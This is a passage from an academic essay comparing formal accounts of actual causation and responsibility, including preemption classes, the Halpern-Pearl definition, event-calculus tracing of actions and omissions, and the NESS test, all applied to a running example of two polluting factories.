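The four runs show that a case is overdetermined, but not whether it involves preemption or duplication. To tell which, Sarmiento and colleagues trace the path from each act to the outcome, a sequence of events in which each helps to trigger the next. They illustrate the classes with an electric chair, adapted from the firing squad, where several soldiers shoot together so that nobody knows who killed the prisoner. A man is strapped to electrodes in a circuit with a voltage source and two switches in parallel. Current reaches him if the source is on and at least one switch is closed. One person turns on the source, and two others each operate a switch through ropes, pulleys and gears.

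If something interrupts the second person's causal path, the case is one of preemption. The preemption is early if an event on the other path causes the interruption, and late if the outcome itself does. If both paths run to completion, the classification depends on whether they trigger the outcome in the same way and whether they finish at the same time.

| Class | What happens in the circuit |
|---|---|
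| Early preemption | One person's mechanism disables the other's before it can close its switch. |
| Late preemption | One switch closes and the man dies. The other closes too late, because an execution requires a living person. |
| Synchronous duplicative | Both switches close at the same moment, and current flows through both. |
| Asynchronous duplicative | One switch closes after the other, and both are closed when the current flows. |
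| Symmetric | Both mechanisms close the same switch at the same moment. |
| Trumping | Both mechanisms act on the same switch, but the later one finds it already closed. |

Sarmiento and colleagues derived these classes by checking all thirteen ways two time intervals can relate, such as one overlapping the other or ending before the other begins. For completed paths, only the order in which they finished mattered. The table assumes that each act has a single path to the outcome and that the two acts together create no new paths. If one act reached the outcome by three paths and the other by one, several classes might apply at once, and Sarmiento and colleagues leave open how to handle such cases.

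Taken literally, the four-run definition also excludes most cases of late preemption, because it requires the outcome to occur at the same time step in each of the first three runs. A backup that arrives too late would usually have produced the outcome later, as when one forest fire burns down a house just before another reaches it. The speaker-first version of the factories story fails the definition for this reason. To include such cases, the definition has to allow for some delay.

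The classification also cannot replace a causal test, because the program must already be able to decide whether one event helped to trigger another before it can trace a path. Sarmiento and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of that relation to the user. Their classes are more useful for checking a proposed definition of causation against a whole category of cases rather than a few examples. Sarmiento and colleagues require a definition to name only the preempting act in cases of preemption, and both acts in duplicative and symmetric cases. The but-for test meets neither requirement. They prove that their own earlier definition, based on Wright's idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, meets both.

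### Two collapsed bridges

How we classify a case can depend on how we model it. Sarmiento and colleagues discuss a boat that has to stop on a river because bridge A has collapsed in front of it. Bridge B, further on, has also collapsed. If the modeller specifies that the boat stops when there is an obstacle directly ahead, it stops at A and never reaches B. The case is then one of late preemption, and only the collapse of A is a cause.

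Suppose instead that the boat stops because the river is blocked. If the model has separate facts for "blocked at A" and "blocked at B", the case is duplicative, and either synchronous or asynchronous depending on when the bridges fell. If the model has a single fact, "river blocked", the case is symmetric if the bridges fell together and trumping if they did not. In some formal languages, an event cannot cause a fact that is already true, so the trumping case becomes early preemption. The boat example can therefore illustrate all six classes.

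Philosophers have argued over trumping in particular. Sarmiento and colleagues quote Ned Hall and Laurie Paul, who hold that such cases are really symmetric overdetermination or late preemption. In the bridge example, people can agree about everything that happened on the river and still disagree about which facts made the boat stop, which may be why the dispute has lasted.

A model's level of detail can also change how it classifies a case. Suppose one assassin poisons a victim's drink and another shoots the victim before the poison works. In a coarse model, this is late preemption, because the poison fails only once the victim is dead. A finer model might show that bleeding from the gunshot wound kept the poison from spreading through the body, which would make the case early preemption. The shooter is the cause in both models, so the level of detail doesn't affect the verdict here.

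Blame in the factory case can depend on the choice of model. For a complaint about the day the water was cut off, it makes sense to model the loss of water as a single event. In the speaker-first version, the medicine factory's waste then comes too late, and only the speaker factory is a cause. For a complaint about the weeks that followed, the shortage is better modelled as continuing hour by hour for as long as the lake is too polluted. Once the second discharge arrives, either factory's waste would be enough to keep the shortage going, so the case is no longer preemption and the medicine factory has a share in causing the shortage in every later hour.

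### How courts handle such cases

The U.S. Supreme Court avoided the question in *Burrage*, but other courts have had to answer it. In *Doull v. Foster*, a malpractice case that Justia summarises, the highest court of Massachusetts kept the but-for test as the standard, even where the parties allege several causes. For the rare cases with more than one sufficient cause, it added a jury instruction that starts with the example of twin fires, each of which would have done the damage alone. Under the instruction, as the law firm MDMC quotes it, factual causation is satisfied if each cause was sufficient without the other and was "in operation at the time the plaintiff's harm occurs".

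Both factories meet the sufficiency requirement, because either discharge alone would have deprived the village of water. In the speaker-first version, the medicine factory fails the timing requirement because it had not started up when the water was lost. In the simultaneous version, both factories meet the timing requirement as well. These results match the verdicts of Sarmiento and colleagues, although a jury would still have to decide whether the harm occurred in an hour or over several weeks.

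The but-for test can also fail when no single cause is sufficient, as a British insurance dispute shows. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered whether business interruption policies covered losses from the Covid-19 pandemic and the government's response to it. Some policies covered disease within a certain radius of the premises. The insurers relied on the but-for test, which favoured them because the government would have imposed a national lockdown with or without the infections near any particular shop. According to Insurance Times, the judges called the test "sometimes inadequate" and held that a policyholder needed to show only one case of Covid-19 within the radius. According to Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court's Application of Causation Principles Has Wide Implications* (2021), when a loss has several concurrent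 causes in insurance, an event can be a proximate cause without passing the but-for test. The infections resemble the votes on the toxic product more than the twin fires, because no single infection was necessary or sufficient for the lockdown.

In *A scalable approach to causal responsibility*, Dyrkolbotn objects that the law's corrections to the but-for test are ad hoc. He lists six principles that lawyers use to identify causes the test misses, and argues that without a coherent theory these principles invite opportunistic claims about responsibility. This may be tolerable in court, because jurors can usually recognise a fire that was burning when the house came down. A program can do the same only if its model includes the order of events, which HERA's equations leave out.

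## The Halpern-Pearl definition and its costs

The but-for test removes an act and lets everything else adjust, so a backup cause can produce the outcome instead. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also ask whether the outcome would have happened without the act, but they hold some of the other facts fixed. They published their definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), and he calls this version the modified definition. Recent work such as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses it. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation is still the most influential.

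### The three conditions

The candidate cause X = x can be one fact or several facts joined by "and". Call the outcome φ. In a given causal model and context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both actually hold.
2. There is a set W of other variables, whose actual values are w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, the outcome would not have happened if X had been different and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
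3. X = x is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition. The third condition excludes irrelevant facts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When a cause consists of several facts, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

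The variables in W must keep their actual values because almost anything makes a difference in some imaginable situation. If two people each throw a rock at a bottle, either throw would matter if the other person had not thrown. Halpern observes that when people argue over who broke the bottle, they point to whose rock actually hit it. The restriction also simplifies the definition. If the act and everything in W have their actual values, the model returns the actual outcome, so the definition needs no further condition to check that the act was enough to produce it.

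### Suzy and Billy

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, and his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. A model with the single equation Shatters := SuzyThrows or BillyThrows treats the two children identically, so Halpern and Pearl add a variable for each rock's hitting the intact bottle:

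SuzyHits := SuzyThrows

BillyHits := BillyThrows and not SuzyHits

Shatters := SuzyHits or BillyHits

In the actual context, both children throw, SuzyHits is 1, and BillyHits is 0. If we set SuzyThrows to 0 and change nothing else, BillyHits becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. But if we also hold BillyHits at its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause.

Billy's throw is not an actual cause. If we set BillyThrows to 0, Suzy's rock still hits, even when we hold other variables at their actual values. To make Billy's throw matter, we would have to hold SuzyHits at 0, but its actual value is 1.

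The same method works if Billy waits and throws only when Suzy does not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold fixed the fact that he did not throw, and the shattering then depends on Suzy's throw.

### Applying the definition to the factories

In the simultaneous version of the factories story, S, M and T are all 1 and Harm := S or (M and T). Suppose first that the broken treatment plant (T) is part of the context, so that only S and M are candidate causes. As with the but-for test, changing only one of them does not prevent the harm, even if the other variables are held at their actual values. Setting both to 0 does prevent it, so "S = 1 and M = 1" is a cause, and each discharge is part of that cause.

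If T is a variable inside the model, there is a second joint cause, "S = 1 and T = 1", because the village would also have kept its water if the speaker factory had stayed shut and the treatment plant had worked. M and T do not form a joint cause, since the speaker factory's waste is enough without them. The speaker factory is part of both joint causes, while the medicine factory is part of only one.

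Halpern discusses a similar case, in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 50 kilograms to kill the fish, the two companies are jointly a cause, like the factories. If it took 120, each company is a but-for cause. If it took 80, only A is a cause, although Halpern notes that in legal cases people typically want to count B as a contributor too.

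The speaker-first version needs extra variables, as the rocks did:

LossBySpeaker := S

LossByMedicine := M and T and not LossBySpeaker

Harm := LossBySpeaker or LossByMedicine

The actual value of LossByMedicine is 0, because the water was already gone when the medicine factory started up. If we hold it at 0 and set S to 0, the village keeps its water, so S by itself is a cause. Setting M to 0 does not change the outcome. M is not part of a joint cause with S either, because S meets the definition without M and the third condition therefore excludes M. These verdicts match those of Sarmiento and colleagues in both versions if we count part of a cause as a cause.

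### Why the definition changed

The 2001 and 2005 versions allowed the other variables to take values they never actually had. To stop this from making Billy a cause, both versions also required the act to remain sufficient for the outcome under a range of variations. The 2005 version widened that range in response to a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. In the example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, but only C shoots. Under the 2001 version, A's loading was a cause because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version also covers the case where neither B nor C shoots. The prisoner then lives even though A loaded the gun, so the loading is not a cause.

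Later counterexamples included an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2005 version, only the 17 winning votes are causes of the victory, but if a third candidate is on the ballot and gets no votes, the two losing votes are causes as well. The modified definition avoids this because it does not include votes that nobody cast. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier versions, so the modification can only remove causes.

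In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) gives another reason to prefer the modified definition. He proves that it is equivalent to one way of formalising Wright's idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Neither earlier version is equivalent to any of the formalisations he considers.

### How hard it is to check a cause

A program that applies the definition directly has to search for a suitable set W. With 20 other variables, there are more than a million sets to try. Halpern proved that checking whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete. A program can verify a suggested set quickly, but finding one can take an exponential search, as can checking a plan for double effect. Checking a joint cause is D₁ᴾ-complete, because the program must also show that no part of the joint cause is itself a cause.

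The earlier versions are harder still. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) proved that the 2005 version is D₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. The 2001 version is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general, and NP-complete if every variable can take only two values.

Causes are much easier to check in some models. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) studies the diagrams that engineers use to show how component failures combine into the failure of a system. In these diagrams, a program can check a cause under the modified definition in polynomial time, while checking under both earlier versions remains NP-complete. If a model contains only "and" and "or", undoing one failure never triggers another, so holding variables fixed doesn't help and the search for W is unnecessary. The factories' original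 equation has this form, but the speaker-first model doesn't because it contains "not".

For large models, *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers algorithms that enforce minimality only approximately. That may be acceptable for finding a fault in a machine, but it is riskier for assigning blame, because minimality keeps irrelevant events, such as a sneeze, from being counted as part of the cause of a fire.

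### Holding a variable fixed can break the equations

To show that the speaker factory caused the loss, we had to imagine that it stayed shut, that the medicine factory discharged untreated waste, and that the village still had water. This combination is impossible under the model's equations. Sarmiento and colleagues object that such impossible situations have no place in a factual inquiry. They quote Halpern's remark that by fixing BillyHits at 0, "I am sort of violating the way the world works". They also compare choosing which interventions to allow with making a policy choice, and Wright wanted to keep policy choices out of the causal stage. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, calls the underlying assumption "interventionism" and rejects it in his definition, CNESS.

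The but-for test overrides whatever led the speaker factory to start up, which only changes a decision, whereas holding LossByMedicine at 0 stops polluted water from having its usual effect. The two interventions differ in this way even if, as one reply goes, every intervention overrides an equation.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) concede that fixing variables seems ad hoc at first, but defend it as a way to isolate one causal path. Suppose that gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through prejudice about who repays loans. To find the effect through salary alone, we change the applicant's gender and hold the lender's perception of reliability fixed. The question makes sense even if no such applicant exists. Likewise, holding LossByMedicine fixed isolates the effect of the speaker factory's waste along its own path.

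*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) shows that a different account of "what would have happened" can express the same definition without searching for variables to hold fixed. This makes the definition look less contrived but does not change its verdicts.

The comparison with policy choices seems weaker, at least against the modified definition. That definition allows W to be any set of variables held at their actual values, and a program can try every such set, so nobody chooses W to suit the case. A modeller has far more freedom in choosing which variables to include in the model.

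### Verdicts depend on the choice of variables

Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has a single variable for which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival. If the model has separate variables for "on the left track" and "on the right track", we can hold "on the left track" at its actual value of 0 and imagine the switch unflipped. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch is a cause.

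Halpern considers a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match start together, when either would have been enough. If the modeller adds one variable for "the match alone started it", only the lightning is a cause. If the model has variables for the lightning alone, the match alone and both together, the lightning and the match are each a cause in their own right. The same thing can happen in the simultaneous version of the factories story. If the modeller adds one variable for "the medicine factory's waste alone took the water", the speaker factory becomes the only cause, and the medicine factory is not even part of a cause. The equations are then the same as in the speaker-first version, with the variables renamed, although both factories started at the same moment.

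In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) considers this sensitivity a strength, arguing that it rightly shifts the dispute to which model better represents the world, a question lawyers already argue about. This is a good reply for a courtroom, where the medicine factory's lawyers could propose the model that suits their client and the speaker factory's lawyers could attack it. It is less reassuring when a program is given a single model in advance and nobody is there to challenge it.

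Even a reasonable model can produce odd results. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that equations alone are not enough, and added information about what normally happens. He and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later developed this into a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. An imagined situation can show that something is a cause only if the situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. A train on neither track is less normal than one on the right-hand track, so flipping the switch no longer counts as a cause.

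The ranking also helps when a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the person dies. Under all three versions of the definition, the bodyguard's act therefore counts as a cause of the person's survival, although there would have been no poison without it. The ranking excludes this verdict because it depends on the assassin adding poison without the antidote, which the assassin would not do.

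But the same reasoning threatens the verdict that Suzy's throw was a cause. To reach that verdict, we imagined that Billy threw accurately at an intact bottle and somehow failed to hit it, which also contradicts the story. A modeller who wants to count Suzy as a cause but not the bodyguard has to rank Billy's inexplicable miss as at least as normal as what actually happened, and it is hard to see any reason to do so except to get the desired verdict.

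### Beckers's counterexamples

Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and much of the debate therefore relies on examples. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) argues against the modified definition with cases where it finds a cause although there seems to be none, and cases where it misses one.

The first is a variant of the prisoner's death. A loads B's gun and B does not shoot, but C now shoots because B does not. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would have held his fire and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him, so A's loading is part of a cause, even though nobody fired the gun. In the original story, where C's decision did not depend on B, A's loading was not part of a cause.

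Beckers's 2021 paper includes six cases of this sort, all of which use the factories' equation. In each case, both factories discharge and the village loses its water. The cases differ in whether the medicine factory's treatment plant is broken and in how this is connected to the speaker factory's discharge.

| Treatment plant | Connection with the speaker factory | Is the medicine factory's discharge part of a cause? |
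|---|---|---|
| Broken | None | Yes |
| Broken | The speaker factory's discharge breaks it | No |
| Broken | The speaker factory discharges because it is broken | Yes |
| Working | None | No |
| Working | The speaker factory's discharge keeps it working | No |
| Working | The speaker factory discharges because it is working | Yes |

The last row is the hardest to accept, because the medicine factory's waste is clean when it reaches the river. The definition Beckers proposes in the 2021 paper counts the medicine factory as a cause if and only if its treatment plant is broken.

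If a defender of the definition clears the loader because A's loading was only part of a cause, they must also clear both factories, at least in the simple model. Strictly, the definition counts A's loading and B's not shooting as a cause only jointly. Each discharge in the simultaneous version of the factories story is likewise only part of a cause.

The second kind of case comes from Ivar Rosenberg and Clark Glymour's review of Halpern's book on causation. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. Any one bullet would have killed the victim. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have fired, so he is a but-for cause. No other gang member is, because the victim would still have died if that member had not fired. The other members are not part of a joint cause with the leader either, because he passes the test alone. Under the definition,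 only the leader is a cause, a result Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable".

The factories' automated agents could produce the same result. Suppose the medicine factory's agent starts production whenever the speaker factory does, so that M := S. Both factories still discharge at the same moment, as in the simultaneous version, but now only the speaker factory is a cause, because the medicine factory's agent copies it.

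Halpern could reply that someone can deserve blame without being a cause, since his separate measure of blame depends on what an agent expected. He could also add variables for the different ways the victim might have died, as he did for the forest fire. If we hold "the leader's bullet alone killed him" at its actual value of 0, the death also depends on the other gang member's shot, so that shot becomes a cause. But the definition doesn't require the modeller to include that variable, and a modeller would most likely add it because they already believed that the followers helped to kill him.

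## Tracing causes through events, actions and omissions

Causal models like those of HERA and Halpern have no built-in representation of time, so a modeller who cares which factory polluted the lake first must add variables such as LossByMedicine. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) also object that such models do not separate lasting conditions from changes, or actions from omissions, and that both distinctions matter to responsibility. Their own programs describe a case as a series of events and trace how one event led to another. The 2015 version and its successor in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017) do only this tracing. The version in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018) also checks what would have happened if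 an agent had chosen differently.

### From a run of events to a verdict

The 2017 framework has four parts. An action model computes what happens and what is true at each moment from a starting situation and the agents' actions. A causal model then traces which events led to which. A "model of the Good" assigns values to events, and a "model of the Right" applies a moral principle to determine which actions are permissible. The action and causal models contain no moral information, so a user can change the principle or the values without changing the account of what happened.

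Berreby and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. If the Good is helpfulness, each cure counts as +1 and each death as −1, and act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, with a total of +20. If the Good is respect for the right to life, every patient who survives counts as +1, including those whom the treatment leaves unchanged, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha, which kills the fewest. The program finds in the causal trace that 30 of Gamma's cures use organs from the 30 patients Gamma kills, so double effect forbids Gamma under either definition of the Good.

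The action model uses the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. According to Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, it takes a record of what happens when, together with a description of what actions do, and infers what is true when. If eating makes someone happy and she eats at noon, she is happy at five past, provided that nothing upsets her in between. Her happiness is a fluent, meaning a property of the world that can change over time. One of the program's rules, slightly simplified, is:

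holds(F, T+1) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, F)

The sign :- means "if", and the comma means "and". Under this rule, fluent F is true at time T+1 if event E occurs at time T and F is one of its effects. Another rule keeps a fluent true until some event ends it. The program uses answer set programming, a style of logic programming in which the solver returns every consistent set of conclusions. If the modeller leaves the agents' actions open, each set describes one possible history.

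An automatic event occurs as soon as its preconditions hold, whereas an action also requires an agent to perform it. In the 2015 trolley model, throwing the switch only puts the train on the first section of the side track. Automatic events then move the train along one section at a time until it reaches the section where the man is walking, where a crash occurs that has his death as an effect.

The causal model follows the same links. An event causes a fluent if it makes that fluent true. A fluent causes an automatic event if it is one of the event's preconditions and the event occurs. The program chains these links to derive that throwing the switch caused the crash. It does not identify the most important cause. If Caitlyn speeds and has an accident, Berreby and colleagues accept her speeding, the car's horsepower and the existence of the road as causes, since all contributed to the accident.

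### Causing, enabling, preventing and excluding

The four causal relations in the 2018 version differ in whether an event helps bring about a later event or stops it, and in whether the later event is automatic or a choice.

| | The later event is automatic | The later event is an agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier event makes a precondition true | causes | enables |
| The earlier event removes a precondition | prevents | excludes |

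If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm, whereas John would cause the harm if he harmed Sam himself. Berreby and colleagues separate the two relations because an agent may be fully responsible for the automatic events it sets off, but not for what another person freely decides to do. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets to close a door and so enables a burglary without causing it. They see the same distinction in the debate over euthanasia and assisted suicide, where a doctor who injects a lethal drug causes the death, while one who hands it to the patient enables the patient's own act.

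In the model, causation carries through a chain of causes but not through an act that only enables a choice, so the trace from John stops at Pat's decision. Legal philosophers disagree about whether enabling someone else's wrong counts as causing it. Michael Moore, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré hold that it does not, while John Gardner holds that complicity is a way of causing the wrong. A user who agrees with Gardner can add a rule that anyone who enables a choice also causes what that choice causes. John then becomes a cause of Sam's injury, but so does a bus driver who took Pat to Sam's street, if being there was a precondition of the attack. With or without this rule, the result does not depend on whether John knew what Pat was planning, because the model does not explicitly represent intentions.

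Prevention is harder to trace than causation because the program has to reason about an event that never occurred. An event prevents an automatic event if it meets three conditions:

1. It removes a precondition of the automatic event, or breaks a chain that would have led to it.
2. All the other preconditions hold.
3. The automatic event does not occur.

In the trolley model, throwing the switch prevents the crash with the five workmen. The second condition stops the program from giving credit for preventing harms that were never about to happen. A driver who brakes on an empty road has not prevented a collision. To check the first condition, the program follows causal links that hold in general, whether or not they took effect in this case. It therefore relies on general causal laws, although the rest of the inquiry concerns particular events.

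### How the program represents omissions

An agent can be to blame for a drowning because it failed to act. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that forbidding machines to act in cases where people disagree does not avoid the moral problem, because a decision not to act also has a moral side. One example is a smart home that stayed idle during a fire.

Berreby and colleagues treat an omission as an event tied to a particular action. An omission occurs when the action was possible, no event with higher priority displaced it, and the agent did not perform it. A bystander who could have thrown a rope, swum out or called for help, but did none of these, therefore commits three separate omissions. If a thief has taken the only lifeboat, the theft makes launching it impossible, so the lifeguard's failure to launch it is not an omission.

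An omission leaves the world as it was, so it is difficult to connect to an outcome. The program therefore assigns it causal effects opposite to those of the missing action. Turning off a light would make it false that the light is on, so omitting to turn it off counts as making it true that the light is still on. Likewise, omitting to pull a child out of a pool counts as making it true that the child is still in the water. If being in the water is a precondition of drowning and the child drowns, the program counts the omission as having caused the death.

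Without a restriction, an agent who stood by for an hour would commit the same omission at every time step. The program therefore treats an action as impossible at the step after its omission. This is crude, because a bystander who hesitates for one step cannot dive in at the next.

The causal relations apply equally to actions, omissions and automatic events. If a lifeguard and a tourist each could have saved a child but did not, the trace represents both omissions in the same way. The moral principle that the user adds later determines who had a duty to act and whether killing is worse than letting die.

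### Four tests on alternative histories

After the program traces a relation between a choice and an outcome, it compares the actual history with others that are identical up to the moment of that choice. Berreby and colleagues define four tests and apply them only to actions and omissions, because responsibility concerns what agents choose.

| Test | When the choice passes | Usual effect on responsibility |
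|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual validity | The outcome does not occur if the program reverses this choice and changes as little else as possible | Raises it |
| Cruciality | The outcome occurs in no history without the choice | Raises it |
| Extrinsic necessity | The outcome occurs in every history without the choice | Lowers it |
| Elicited necessity | The outcome occurs in every history with the choice | Raises it |

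For the simple counterfactual test, the program reverses the choice and keeps every other action that is still possible. If new actions become possible, nobody performs them. This rule stipulates which imaginary world is "nearest" to the actual one, a question philosophers have long argued about. In one of the paper's cases, a man killed himself after the state refused him asylum. The refusal passes the test if he would have lived with asylum status and everything else unchanged. It can pass even if a later personal tragedy might still have driven him to suicide.

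Cruciality is a stricter condition. A doctor's failure to notice early on that a man was using drugs is crucial to what followed if only the doctor could have noticed, but not if any of the man's relatives could have noticed too. Berreby and colleagues admit that the presence of others who could have noticed does not always reduce the blame. The blame may be shared among more people, but a group that had many chances to help may also have failed more badly than one person with a single chance.

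Extrinsic necessity corresponds to the excuse that the outcome would have happened anyway. This excuse has some force for a driver who hits a man crossing a highway, if another car would certainly have hit him a moment later. It has much less for a gangster who murders someone on his boss's orders and pleads that another member of the gang would have done it. The test gives the same result in both cases, so it does not explain why the excuse is stronger for the driver.

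Elicited necessity concerns whether anyone could still have stopped the outcome after the agent made a choice. A cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get into the kitchen, makes the fire unavoidable. If the cook instead expects the next baker to turn the oven off, the fire is still avoidable when the cook leaves, even if the baker doesn't turn up and the kitchen burns down.

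Some combinations of results are impossible, because a crucial choice always passes the simple counterfactual test and a choice whose outcome was extrinsically necessary always fails it. The most puzzling combination is an outcome that was certain without the choice but avoidable with it. For example, a patient who would certainly have died without an operation might die during surgery. Berreby and colleagues note that such a choice may be better understood as an attempt to avoid the outcome, even when the operation caused the death.

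They do not combine the four results into a score. The tests are meant as material for definitions of responsibility, including other people's. For instance, Emiliano Lorini and colleagues hold an agent actively responsible for any outcome it brings about that was not inevitable. In the program, this definition becomes elicited necessity without extrinsic necessity.

### The rescue after the car wreck

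To run the last three tests, the program builds a tree of every possible history. In the paper's example, Paul finds an injured driver in a wrecked car. He gives first aid at time 1, takes the driver to safety at time 2 and calls for help at time 3, and the driver recovers fully. Without first aid, the driver dies. Paul can call for help only after he has done the other two. If he does not call, the driver recovers partially, and muscle rehabilitation then becomes possible and can complete the recovery. The name of each history lists the times at which a choice differs from the parent history in the tree.

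| History | What happens | Full recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | First aid, safety, call | Yes |
| s1 | No first aid | No |
| s2 | First aid, but Paul does not take the driver to safety | No |
| s3 | First aid, safety, no call, no rehabilitation | No |
| s35 | First aid, safety, no call, rehabilitation | Yes |

Paul's call passes the simple counterfactual test. Reversing it leads to s3, because the program adds no new actions, and the driver does not recover fully in s3. The call was not crucial, because the driver also recovers fully in s35, where nobody calls. Full recovery was not extrinsically necessary, because it does not happen in s3. But the call made it necessary, because the driver recovers fully in s0, the only history in which Paul calls.

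First aid makes the next step of the rescue possible, and so enables a later choice, but enabling does not carry through a chain. Unless the modeller also lists first aid as a precondition of recovery itself, the program finds no link between the aid and the recovery and never runs the tests on that pair. Stopping the trace at Pat's free decision seems reasonable when we are judging John, but much less so when we are judging Paul and the later decisions are his own. Berreby and colleagues plan to trace responsibility for sets of choices by one agent or a group, which might solve this problem.

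### Tracing first and asking counterfactual questions second

An act that fails the but-for test can still count as a cause in the 2018 program, although the case for holding the agent responsible is then weaker. Tracing first also saves computation, because the program tests only pairs of events it has already linked. Berreby and colleagues explain the advantage of tracing with the version of the Suzy and Billy example in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not. Suzy's rock hits the bottle, so the trace leads back to her, and what Billy would have done is irrelevant to whether she broke it.

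The speaker-first version of the factories story works in the same way. The speaker factory's discharge pollutes the lake, which triggers an automatic event: the water plant stops supplying the village. The medicine factory starts up after that event, so the trace identifies only the speaker factory. The speaker factory's choice fails the simple counterfactual test and is not crucial, because the medicine factory would have polluted the lake anyway. But the loss is not extrinsically necessary, since both factories could have stayed shut. If nobody can clean the lake in time, the discharge also makes the loss unavoidable, and the speaker factory is responsible by Lorini's definition.

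Tracing first can also miss someone whom a but-for test would catch. If the lifeguard would certainly have used the stolen boat to save a drowning child, the child would have lived but for the theft. The trace, however, records only that the thief excluded a rescue. The program has no rule connecting an excluded choice to the harm that choice would have prevented, so it never applies the four tests to the thief. Berreby and colleagues did not add such rules because each would commit the program to a philosophical position.

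### One choice at a time

The simple counterfactual test needs only one extra history for each choice. The other tests need the whole tree, which can double in size with every additional choice. The car wreck has four choices but only five histories, because skipping an early step of the rescue rules out the later ones. If all four choices were always open, there would be 16 histories. The program also treats every effect as certain, so it cannot represent a call for help that only improves the driver's chances.

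Only one choice can arise at each time step. This restriction is more serious for the factories because it rules out the simultaneous version of the story. A modeller could let one factory start a step earlier, but if the water plant stops as soon as the lake is polluted, blame in the trace falls on whichever factory the modeller happened to put first. Berreby and colleagues leave preemption and overdetermination to future work. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) extends the approach to several agents acting at once. Sarmiento and colleagues later gave a causal definition for simultaneous events, but it does not yet cover preventing or enabling.

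## The NESS test written for planning systems

Sarmiento and colleagues based their definition for simultaneous events on a test from tort law. In 1985, Wright proposed replacing the but-for test with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition caused an outcome if and only if it was a necessary element of some set of earlier, actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

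Under the but-for test, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply the NESS test, we first find a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome, then check whether the set would still be sufficient without the act. If it would not, the act is a cause. In the simultaneous version of the factories story, the speaker factory's discharge (S) is a sufficient set by itself. The medicine factory's discharge (M) and its broken treatment plant (T) form another. Without M, the broken plant pollutes nothing, and without T, the medicine factory's waste is harmless. S, M and T are therefore all causes, even though the village would still have lost its water if any one of them had been absent. The set of all three is also sufficient, and remains so if any one is removed, but an act has to be necessary for only one sufficient set.

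Wright later specified that the set must be causally sufficient, which is stricter than logically sufficient. If only pollution can cut off the village's water, dry taps are logically sufficient to prove that the lake is polluted, but they didn't cause the pollution. A causally sufficient set fulfils every condition of one of Wright's causal laws, which run only from cause to effect. Sarmiento and colleagues hold that in the speaker-first version only the speaker factory's set had all its conditions met. The factories' equation can't express this because it leaves out time.

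### From facts back to actions

Planning systems, which search for a series of actions that will reach a goal, represent time. Sarmiento and colleagues use an action language based on PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Their language has fluents, actions and automatic events, as the programs of Berreby and colleagues do, but it allows several events to occur at the same time step.

The program distinguishes an event's listed effects from its actual effects, which are the fluents it changed. For example, if someone presses a switch to turn on a light that is already on, the press occurs but has no actual effect.

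Suppose that some condition, such as "current reaches the man", is true at a certain time. Sarmiento and colleagues find its causes in four steps:

1. Find a minimal set of facts that makes the condition true. All of them must hold at that time, and if any one were missing, the rest would not be enough. This set is called a backing.
2. Find the events that made those facts true. Each fact must have been false just before, and no smaller group of events at that moment would have made it true.
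3. Check that each fact stayed true from then on. If a switch closed, opened and closed again, only the last closing counts.
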